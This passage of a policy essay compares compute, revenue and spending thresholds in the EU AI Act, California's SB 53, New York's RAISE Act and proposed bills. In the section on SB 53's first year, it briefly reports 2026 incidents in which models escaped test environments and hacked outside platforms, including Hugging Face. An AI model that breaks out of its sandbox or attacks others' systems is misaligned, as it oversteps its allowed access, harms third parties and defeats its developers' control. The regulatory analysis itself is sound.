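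A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as developers use more compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median forecast of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, their range is 45 to 148.

1. *Project the world's AI compute.* Kumar and Manning assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a study of chip supply and use, and 6.3, the past growth in training compute. The lower figure gets three times the weight.
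2. *Set aside the part that trains released models.* They assume 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research and to running models for users.
3. *Estimate the largest model.* In most past years, the largest model used between 10% and 50% of all training compute.
4. *Divide the compute among models of different sizes.* Between 2017 and 2023, each tenfold step up in model size received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. They assume that this pattern continues, and count the models above each threshold.

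The result isn't a forecast of how many models the Act will cover, because it includes models that nobody offers in the EU and leaves out models that other companies have modified. It also relies on a database of "notable" models, which misses some lesser-known ones. The pattern in the last step comes from a period when few developers could train at this scale and may not hold now that more can.

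Kumar and Manning cite estimates that put the actual number at about 30 in April 2025. Growth at a constant percentage rate from there to 165 would bring it to about 65 by the end of 2026. There seems to be no published count for late 2026. Leading developers rarely disclose their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The Commission receives the notifications and could publish a total without naming anyone, which would be an easy way to show whether the threshold is working as intended.

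Other forecasts show how uncertain these numbers are. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but 10 or 80 in its more extreme scenarios. It counts a model and its later versions as one if they share a pre-training run. The Commission's guidelines also count them as one when the original provider makes the changes.

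The Commission has few people to examine these models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the median forecast is right, there will be more than four models for each of those employees by the end of 2028. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was already facing criticism by October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

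### A fixed line or one that moves

One remedy is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little change over time. A unit of 36 people could examine that many properly. Erben and colleagues also want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the current threshold to 10^26 FLOP. (Whether 10^25 is too low is also in dispute in the United States.)

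The main problem with a moving threshold is that a model doesn't become safer when somebody trains a larger one. If the largest run grows from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of it rises from 10^25 to 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then leave the upper tier because a rival had trained a larger one, although its own capabilities hadn't changed. The danger may fall over time if society builds better defences, for instance by using newer models to find and fix security flaws, but that depends on the defences, not on the size of the largest run.

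More efficient training methods make this problem worse. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a training run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that once took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same capabilities, but a regulator with limited staff needs it to rise. Erben and colleagues recognise this conflict. They would rely on designation to cover capable models below the threshold, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

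A moving threshold is also hard for developers to plan around. They may not know the size of a competitor's largest run, and the competitor could time its disclosure to shift the threshold. With a fixed threshold, a developer can tell before buying computing time whether the duties will apply. Reviewing the threshold regularly, twice a year as Erben and colleagues suggest, would keep most of this certainty if regulators announced changes well in advance.

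The choice is easier if different duties have different thresholds. Reading a notification or an incident report takes a regulator little time, so a fixed threshold can apply to these even if it eventually covers hundreds of models. A full evaluation takes a lot of expert time, so it makes sense to reserve evaluations for the models nearest the frontier. The Act already allows something like this, because the Commission decides which models to evaluate. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would therefore save the Commission less time than it appears to, and it would end mandatory incident reports for all models between the old and new thresholds, unless the Commission designated them individually.

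## California, New York and Illinois: compute combined with revenue

The EU's AI Act puts developers in the same tier if their models took the same compute to train, regardless of revenue. California's SB 53 also starts from compute, but uses revenue to decide which developers owe the full set of duties. Its trigger came from a bill vetoed in 2024 and amendments made in the summer of 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

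### SB 1047: compute and training cost

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that took 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of the bill that followed, described SB 1047 as mainly a safety measure. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same committee had proposed outside audits from 2028, and *SB 1047* required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

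The yearly updates mattered because a cost threshold exempts more powerful models as computing gets cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's figures, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about 1.1 × 10^27 by around 2030. A developer could then use ten times SB 1047's compute threshold and still stay under its cost threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

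A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a law that imposes safety measures on certain models implies that those models are the dangerous ones, whereas SB 53 mostly collects information. But Newsom's point about small models still applies, because a law that collects most of its information from large developers will produce little evidence on whether small models are dangerous.

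### How $100 million became $500 million

After the veto, Newsom convened the experts whose report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, came out in June 2025. Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded it into a transparency bill for "the largest AI companies". The new text measured size by compute alone, covering anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

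At a hearing on July 16, the committee added a second condition, annual revenue of more than $100 million. It cited the expert report's advice to use compute only as an initial filter, and it wanted to spare smaller start-ups. (The committee also described the compute threshold in FLOP per second, which is the easy confusion mentioned earlier. The bill itself had it right.)

The $100 million figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. The committee adopted the proposal's revenue test but not its alternative test based on spending, so a laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties under the amended bill, even if it spent billions.

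By September, the revenue figure had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the increase among several changes to "address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also describes a law weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. This opposition explains why the figure rose, but not why it rose to $500 million rather than $300 million or $1 billion.

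The September changes narrowed the law but also created a lower tier of duties. The table shows what each version would have required of a developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer's annual revenue | Text of July 8 | After the July 16 amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | Full duties | None | Basic duties |
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
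| Over $500 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

So developers in the middle row got off more lightly in September, while the smallest ones went from owing nothing to owing something.

The new figure is hard to justify under the earlier cost-benefit model, in which the break-even size is *F*/(*b* − *c*). With the invented fixed cost of $2 million, a threshold of $100 million implies that disclosure brings a net benefit of 2 cents per dollar of revenue before the fixed cost, while a threshold of $500 million implies 0.4 cents. Nothing that happened between July and September suggests that disclosure had become only a fifth as useful. The legislature had also made compliance cheaper by dropping audits and simplifying the documents, and a lower fixed cost should mean a lower threshold.

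The $500 million threshold is partly defensible because, once small developers have basic duties, it only decides who must also produce a safety framework and risk summaries. If incident reports from all developers already prevent some of the harm, the extra documents prevent less, and the best threshold for them is higher. But this defence depends on the basic duties preventing harm, and the legislature narrowed the most useful of them, incident reporting, at the same time.

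### What else changed over the summer

The committee's September list is long. The main changes, apart from the tiers, were these:

| Feature | July 2025, after the committee's amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
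| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Loss of control that developers must report | Any that causes death, injury or damage to property | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments for models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| "Catastrophic" harm to people | Over 100 people killed or seriously injured | Over 50 |

The change in the last row went against the trend because halving the casualty threshold widened the set of risks that a framework must address. The alternative test, over $1 billion in damage, stayed the same.

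Dropping the audits left SB 53 without the independent check that securities law imposes on larger companies. The committee had taken the idea of audits from the expert report and from New York's bill, which the committee said also required them. It had set the audits to start in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. California has since started to build that industry by other means, with laws Newsom signed in September 2026 to certify independent verification organisations and register AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a deadline of May 1, 2027 for the certification procedures.

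One objection to thresholds is that they go out of date. Under the July bill, the Attorney General would have revised the definition of a large developer every year from 2027, but the Attorney General later lost this power. The revised definition was meant to be one that a developer could apply before it began training and that outsiders could check. The committee expected more efficient training to lower the compute needed for a dangerous model, and it wanted the Attorney General to be free to replace compute with another measure.

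Even that power did not extend to small developers. If the Attorney General found that developers with few resources, or those well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the office could only report to the legislature with a proposal, and covering those developers would have required a new law.

As passed, SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department cannot change the definitions itself. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* called the loss of that power a notable change. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold itself and designate individual models below it. No California agency can do either, so a capable model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train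 stays outside SB 53 until the legislature acts.

### What each tier owes

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

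| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one and follow it; review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on each new frontier model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | Also summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
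| Models used internally | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same ban also covers statements about following the framework |
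| Whistleblowers | Protect staff who work on safety incidents and report a serious danger or a breach of the law | Also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates |

Either kind of developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

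SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to follow their frameworks. It sets no standard for what they must promise, but it makes whatever they do promise legally binding. This partly shields developers with weak practices, because a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. A developer that promises to delay a release if a model passes a certain test takes on a legal risk that it would avoid by promising to "consider appropriate mitigations." The law would work better if somebody set a minimum level of detail or compared the frameworks publicly.

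A laboratory with $20 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it falls in the lower tier. It must publish which languages the model supports and what the model is meant for, and it must tell the state if the model causes a critical safety incident. It can't lie about catastrophic risk or retaliate against an employee who reports one. But it doesn't have to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or disclose the results if it has.

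This order of priority makes sense on cost. The report on a new model takes perhaps a day to write, and incident reports cost little unless something goes wrong. A risk assessment is expensive for a small laboratory, but it is also the document most likely to reveal that the laboratory has a dangerous model. SB 53 does not require one in the lower tier, so the state would usually learn of the danger only after an incident.

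The gap between large and small developers is wider for models that nobody outside the laboratory can use. The report on a new model is due when the developer makes the model available to a third party. A large developer must still submit summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but a small developer can train a model above 10^26 FLOP and use it privately indefinitely without reporting anything unless an incident occurs.

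### Penalties

A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation. MultiState lists four kinds of violation: failing to publish a compliant document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

SB 53's maximum penalty is low for the companies it applies to. It is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in under an hour. The EU's maximum is at least 3% of turnover. A developer could rationally treat the SB 53 penalty as a fee for keeping an embarrassing risk assessment secret, although penalties for several violations would add up and a public lawsuit would do more damage than the fine.

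SB 1047 set maximum penalties of 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first offence and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

SB 53's civil penalty clause covers only *large* frontier developers. A small frontier developer that conceals an incident has broken the law, but the clause doesn't allow a fine, so any enforcement would have to rest on another law. This removes much of the lower tier's practical effect. A penalty scaled to a firm's size would have addressed the concern about burdening start-ups, and honest ones would have paid nothing.

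### Whose revenue counts

SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Without this rule, a large company could put its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales and have only the basic duties. Google can't do that, because the whole group's revenue counts toward its AI laboratory's total.

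An investor without control is not an affiliate, however much money it has put in. For example, a laboratory that earns $5 million a year and has trained a model above the compute threshold must publish a safety framework if it is owned by a supermarket chain with $2 billion in revenue. An independent laboratory with the same earnings and a similar model need not, even if it has raised $5 billion from investors and has far more money for AI.

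Using the previous calendar year makes the test easy to apply, since a developer knows on January 1 whether it is large, but it also delays the duties. If a laboratory's revenue grows from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, its full duties start in January 2028, by which time it may have released several models to many customers. A year's delay matters more in AI than in most industries because AI companies can grow that fast.

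### Whether revenue is a sensible second test

Company-wide revenue can be criticized as a poor indicator of AI risk. A supermarket's grocery sales don't make its model more dangerous, and a laboratory with no sales can still build a dangerous one.

The best reply is that the compute threshold, which applies first, is meant to measure danger, however well it does so, while revenue stands in for a developer's ability to bear the cost of the longer documents. Revenue from groceries serves that purpose as well as revenue from chatbots, and counting all revenue avoids disputes over how much comes from AI. Google, for example, would otherwise have to decide how much of its search revenue to credit to the model that writes its search summaries. The dispute between Zalando and the European Commission over which users to count suggests what such disputes would look like. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal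 would invite them because it counts only revenue from AI, though a company that sells only AI would face hardly any.

The reply works for the supermarket but not for the independent laboratory. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $70 million, so a hypothetical $2 million for the framework and risk reports would add less than 3%. A developer that can afford the training run can also afford the reports, whatever its revenue. As far as cost is concerned, the compute threshold already excludes nearly everyone the revenue test was meant to protect.

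As computing gets cheaper, paperwork will add proportionally more to the cost of a training run. When the same run costs $9 million, $2 million of paperwork would add more than a fifth to its cost, and a test of ability to pay would then serve a purpose. Revenue would still be a poor measure of that ability for companies that rely on investment, which is why several proposals use AI spending instead.

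### Who is covered, and the first year

SB 53 doesn't make developers register, so outsiders have to use reported revenue and estimates of compute to work out which companies it covers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the obvious candidates for the upper tier. Companies in the lower tier are harder to identify, since a private company with modest sales doesn't have to publish its revenue or compute.

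A covered developer's duties also don't all extend to every model it makes. The reports on new models and the duty to report incidents apply only to frontier models, those that took more than 10^26 operations. For models below that threshold, the law only encourages developers to report incidents. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below it, so Anthropic could choose whether to report an incident involving one of them.

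*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to avoid regulating either too early, when rules may be ineffective, or too late, when they may miss the danger. The law is meant to generate evidence on which later rules can build. The report treats which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to work out during implementation.

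By that standard, incident reporting had a poor first year. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Newsom's office counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Yet it is unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of the year's incidents, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, points out in the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary statements.

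The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four branches, and the Hugging Face case fits none of them comfortably.

1. *Tampering with or stealing a frontier model's weights*, if it causes death or injury. The models attacked somebody else's systems, and no death or injury followed.
2. *Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.* This requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
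3. *Loss of control* that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its models for a time, but nobody was hurt.
4. *Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls*, if it clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This is the nearest fit. OpenAI was testing hacking ability and not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply, but it could argue that the models deceived nobody or that catastrophic risk did not rise.

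Under the July 2025 wording, loss of control also counted if it damaged property or financial interests. An intrusion usually costs the victim money to investigate and repair, so that version would probably have covered the case. The legislature had narrowed the definition to incidents that do actual harm, but the first serious incidents were near misses. Near misses let regulators learn about a risk with the least harm, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of them.

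The companies affected by the law now partly agree with this view. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. In September, Newsom issued an executive order asking for advice on widening the definition to include loss-of-control incidents like those large frontier developers had recently reported.

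The advice arrived in November and went well beyond incident reports. It recommended independent testing throughout a model's development, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, those standards would have no size threshold and would apply even to a start-up that fine-tunes a small model to sort invoices, which is very unlikely to be intended.

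No official figures on the first year are available yet. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The published frameworks and risk summaries will be a better test of the upper tier. Meta and xAI scored very poorly on risk disclosure in the 2025 transparency index, so a clear improvement from either would be good evidence that the duty changes what developers disclose.

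### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 had a revenue test. The RAISE Act defined large developers by their spending: they had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, or be distilled from such a model at a cost of over $5 million.

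The last part of that definition would have closed the distillation loophole that the EU's rules leave open, because New York's minimum cost for covering a student model was a twentieth of the minimum for its teacher.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's. The amendments followed in March 2026.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
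|---|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides 10^26 operations | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Registration, ownership disclosure and a fee | No | Yes | No |

New York's original penalties match what the percentages in California's SB 1047 would give for a model that cost $100 million to train. Both states started with a test based on training cost and substantial fines, and ended with a revenue test and much smaller fines.

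The amended act's additions are modest but useful. Registration shows the state, and possibly the public, which developers are covered, which is still guesswork in California. Ownership disclosure lets a regulator check whether a developer has affiliates whose revenue should count. The fee, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, makes the supervised companies pay for their supervision. These requirements cost little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

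The shorter reporting time is probably the most important difference in practice. A developer that operates in both states must report to New York within three days, so it gains little by waiting another twelve to tell California. The committee noticed the contrast in July 2025 and asked whether 15 days was too slow for an effective response. Its answer was the 24-hour rule for imminent threats, which does not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where speed mattered but no life was at risk.

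Illinois has enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53.

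The laws are similar enough that one framework can largely serve several states, which keeps compliance costs low. But the states also share any mistake in the model they copied. New York's switch to revenue removed the only American test that would have covered a laboratory with heavy spending and no sales. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could affect all three laws.

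### What AB 1 would change

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. The bill would cover more companies and more of model development, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

Both thresholds would change. The compute threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes, which is the EU's figure. Large frontier developers would be those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Bauer-Kahan, so revenue would no longer decide who is large. Here is how three imaginary developers would fare:

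| Developer | Under SB 53 | Under AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratory with no revenue; model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP; spends $800 million a year on frontier research | Basic duties | Full duties |
| Start-up with $30 million in revenue; model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP; spends $40 million | None | Basic duties |
| Supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue; model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP; spends $90 million | Full duties | Basic duties |

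The first and third rows address the criticism of company-wide revenue from both directions. The second shows the drawback of the lower compute threshold, which is that many more small companies would have to find out whether they are covered. Kumar and Manning forecast roughly twice as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and a medium-sized firm with good investors can already afford to train a model above 10^25.

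The duties would also grow. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition of an incident would include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. They would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

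These duties are no longer mainly about disclosure. A company that spends $110 million a year on frontier research can easily afford to publish a framework. Accommodating resident evaluators takes staff time and secure access to unreleased models, and much of that cost will be the same for a company ten times the size. The cost premise therefore matters more for AB 1 than it did for SB 53, yet AB 1 would put its heaviest duties on some companies too small for SB 53's upper tier. The harm premise could justify this after the incidents of 2026, but only if the smallest companies in the new upper tier have models dangerous enough to need an on-site evaluator.

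Mowshowitz endorses AB 1, though he expects legislators to fix its technical problems, and thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been at the start. On scope, that is partly true in a literal sense, because AB 1 would restore the $100 million figure from July 2025, but apply it to spending. If it took effect in 2027, AB 1 would also bring back outside scrutiny three years before the audits that the legislature cut would have begun.

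## A proposed trigger based on AI spending

AB 1 would judge a developer's size by what it spends on frontier research. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for this kind of test in July 2025. They argue for an entity-based trigger, meaning that a law on frontier AI should apply to large companies rather than to particular models or uses of models. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which the trigger would cover, to build a team on frontier AI policy (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

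They think regulating uses is even worse than regulating models. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required businesses that use AI, as well as developers, to have risk plans and impact assessments. As they read the bill, a small firm might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

### The sample wording

The proposal's sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching or surpassing ordinary human thinking across many kinds of task. Without the word "foreseeable", a company could argue that its research isn't covered because it only wanted to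 build a good chatbot.

The clause about plans removes most of the delay in SB 53. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million in 2027 and budgets $1.5 billion for 2028. Its duties start in January 2028, a year earlier than under a test based only on the previous year's spending. A regulator can compare the stated plan with chip orders, cloud contracts and what the laboratory told its investors. A company that lies about its plan can delay its duties by a year at most, because its actual spending then counts.

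Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider counting only spending on computing, or combining a spending test with a compute threshold. Their illustrative figure of $1 billion is high. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, it would pay for the computing in about 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. But the aim is to reach the small group of companies at the frontier, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at five to ten in the United States.

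### Why look at the company

Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might quietly abolish an internal safeguard, or use a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets alongside other systems that no outsider has seen. It might also own two models that are each fairly safe but could do things together that neither could do alone. For example, one might be a capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and the other a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. A law that covered only models above a compute threshold might produce a reassuring report on the agent without requiring one on the weaker model.

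A trigger based on training compute also misses some capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Later events support their view, since SB 53's duty to report incidents leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models for the same reason. A law that applied to whole companies could require incident reports on all of those models.

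Another argument is that companies change more slowly than models do. Legislators without technical training can follow which firms spend the most on AI, but they would struggle to keep up with new training methods. This argument is right about which firms lead but less convincing about the dollar threshold. If computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, a developer that keeps its spending just under $1 billion will be able to buy four times as much computing after a little over four years. The leading firms spend far more than $1 billion and would still be covered, but developers below the threshold would become steadily more capable.

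Ball and Ramakrishnan's best practical point is that a law requiring a report on each "new model" has to define which changes make a model new, since developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to new tools. Counting every small adjustment would create constant paperwork, but if only a fresh training run counts, a large jump in ability can go unreported. Under an entity-based law, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on whatever major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal works partly this way, since it would require risk reports every six months covering every model the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally.

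They would also require a report between those dates whenever a developer makes a major decision likely to substantially increase capability or add a substantial risk of severe harm. This brings back some of the vagueness, because "substantial" is no easier to define than "new". But a developer that misjudges what is substantial delays disclosure only until the next regular report, whereas under a rule that covers new models, a developer that decides its model isn't new may never have to report on it.

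A capability threshold would cover any developer whose model proves dangerous in tests, instead of relying on proxies such as spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to test. A company that found its model could help with biological weapons would take on legal duties it could have avoided by not running the test. Anthropic suggests in its June 2026 proposal that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The two positions are compatible if someone other than the developer runs the tests, or if the law requires testing whether or not a model turns out to be dangerous.

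### Banks and drugs

The paper's main analogy is with banking. In the United States, drug regulation starts from the product. A company develops one drug over many years, tests it and applies for approval, and once the drug has shipped, little that happens inside the company can make it more dangerous. Banks and insurers, by contrast, change their products all the time, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators therefore supervise the bank as a whole, and many of their rules depend on its size.

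In this respect, an AI service is more like a bank account than a pill, because the developer can change the model, its safeguards or the tools it can use at any time, and an attacker who gets into the company can affect every customer at once. The comparison fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't alter those copies, so the product itself deserves the scrutiny. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, likewise argue in a position paper that organisation-level governance does little about risks from open-weight models, and they warn that it can turn into box-ticking.

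Banking is an awkward precedent for public disclosure, however. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that bank supervision in the United States is "super secretive by design". He described one of its tools, the "matter requiring attention", with which a supervisor warns a bank that a legal practice could get out of hand, then checks six months later what has changed. He would like something similar for AI. That tool requires a supervisor with good access to the company and a confidential relationship with it, but the company doesn't have to publish anything, so the analogy supports reporting to an authority much better than it supports publication.

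### Anthropic's revenue-or-spending test

Anthropic published its own proposal on July 7, 2025, the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan. It wanted to identify frontier developers by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, with exemptions for smaller firms. Anthropic gave examples of possible cutoffs for the exemption and asked start-ups for their views on them, though its 2026 version of the proposal is more definite.

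| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One factor, with no figure | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue | About $100 million | Over $500 million from AI, adjusted for inflation |
| Spending | About $1 billion on research or capital | Over $1 billion on AI research |
| Review | Periodic | At least yearly, by a government agency |

In both versions, a developer above the compute threshold needs to meet only one of the financial tests, so a laboratory with no revenue can still be covered. But the revenue and research spending thresholds in the 2025 version were badly matched. A developer with $120 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have been covered, while one with no revenue and $900 million in research spending would not, although the second could train far more powerful models. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million narrowed this gap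 by exempting more companies, but it still left the larger spender uncovered.

### Splitting a company to stay under the line

The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. For example, a laboratory that spends $2.4 billion a year on AI research could set up three companies with the same owner, each spending $800 million and so staying below a $1 billion threshold.

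Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law have long dealt with this trick. They name four methods, some of which would be much more useful here than others.

*Common-control tests* are the most direct. Under the federal Bank Holding Company Act, one company controls another if it has at least 25% of any class of the other's voting shares or can choose most of its directors. It also has control if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence over the other's management. A spending law with such a test would add the three companies' figures together and cover the group. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue in the same way. The paper's sample text refers only to "an individual or entity," so a legislature that copied it would have to add affiliates.

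*The integrated-enterprise test*, which comes from labour law, is whether companies that are separate on paper have connected operations, common management, common ownership and central control of labour relations. In the 1965 case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the Supreme Court treated a small radio station as part of a larger broadcasting group when deciding whether the station was big enough to fall under the national labour board's jurisdiction. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be shared chips, shared model weights and researchers who move between the companies. The test would be useful against a founder who gives each company a different nominal owner.

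*Veil piercing* lets a court hold a company's owners responsible for what the company owes. Courts do this reluctantly. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which the paper also cites, a man hit by a taxi sued the owner of ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable on the claim as first pleaded.

*Substantive consolidation* lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies. It is rare, and the appeals court rejected it in the case the paper cites, *In re Owens Corning*.

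Veil piercing and consolidation were designed to help creditors recover money after something has gone wrong. For a disclosure duty, developers need to know which companies count together before the report is due, so the statute itself should define common control and keep an integrated-enterprise test for cases the definition misses. Under these rules, a developer could rarely avoid the duty by splitting into smaller companies.

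Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect any attempt at evasion to be particularly obvious, because so few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier. In securities law, economists had to detect bunching statistically among thousands of companies, but a regulator watching ten developers can ask why one of them has split into three. Without a rule on affiliates, though, the regulator could only complain about the split.

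Developers have little incentive to split up to stay below the spending threshold. If the paperwork costs $2 million a year, it adds 0.2% to a $1 billion research budget. Keeping three research teams separate enough to convince a court would cost much more, because they could no longer share their chips or their best model. A developer would probably do this only if it wanted to hide something.

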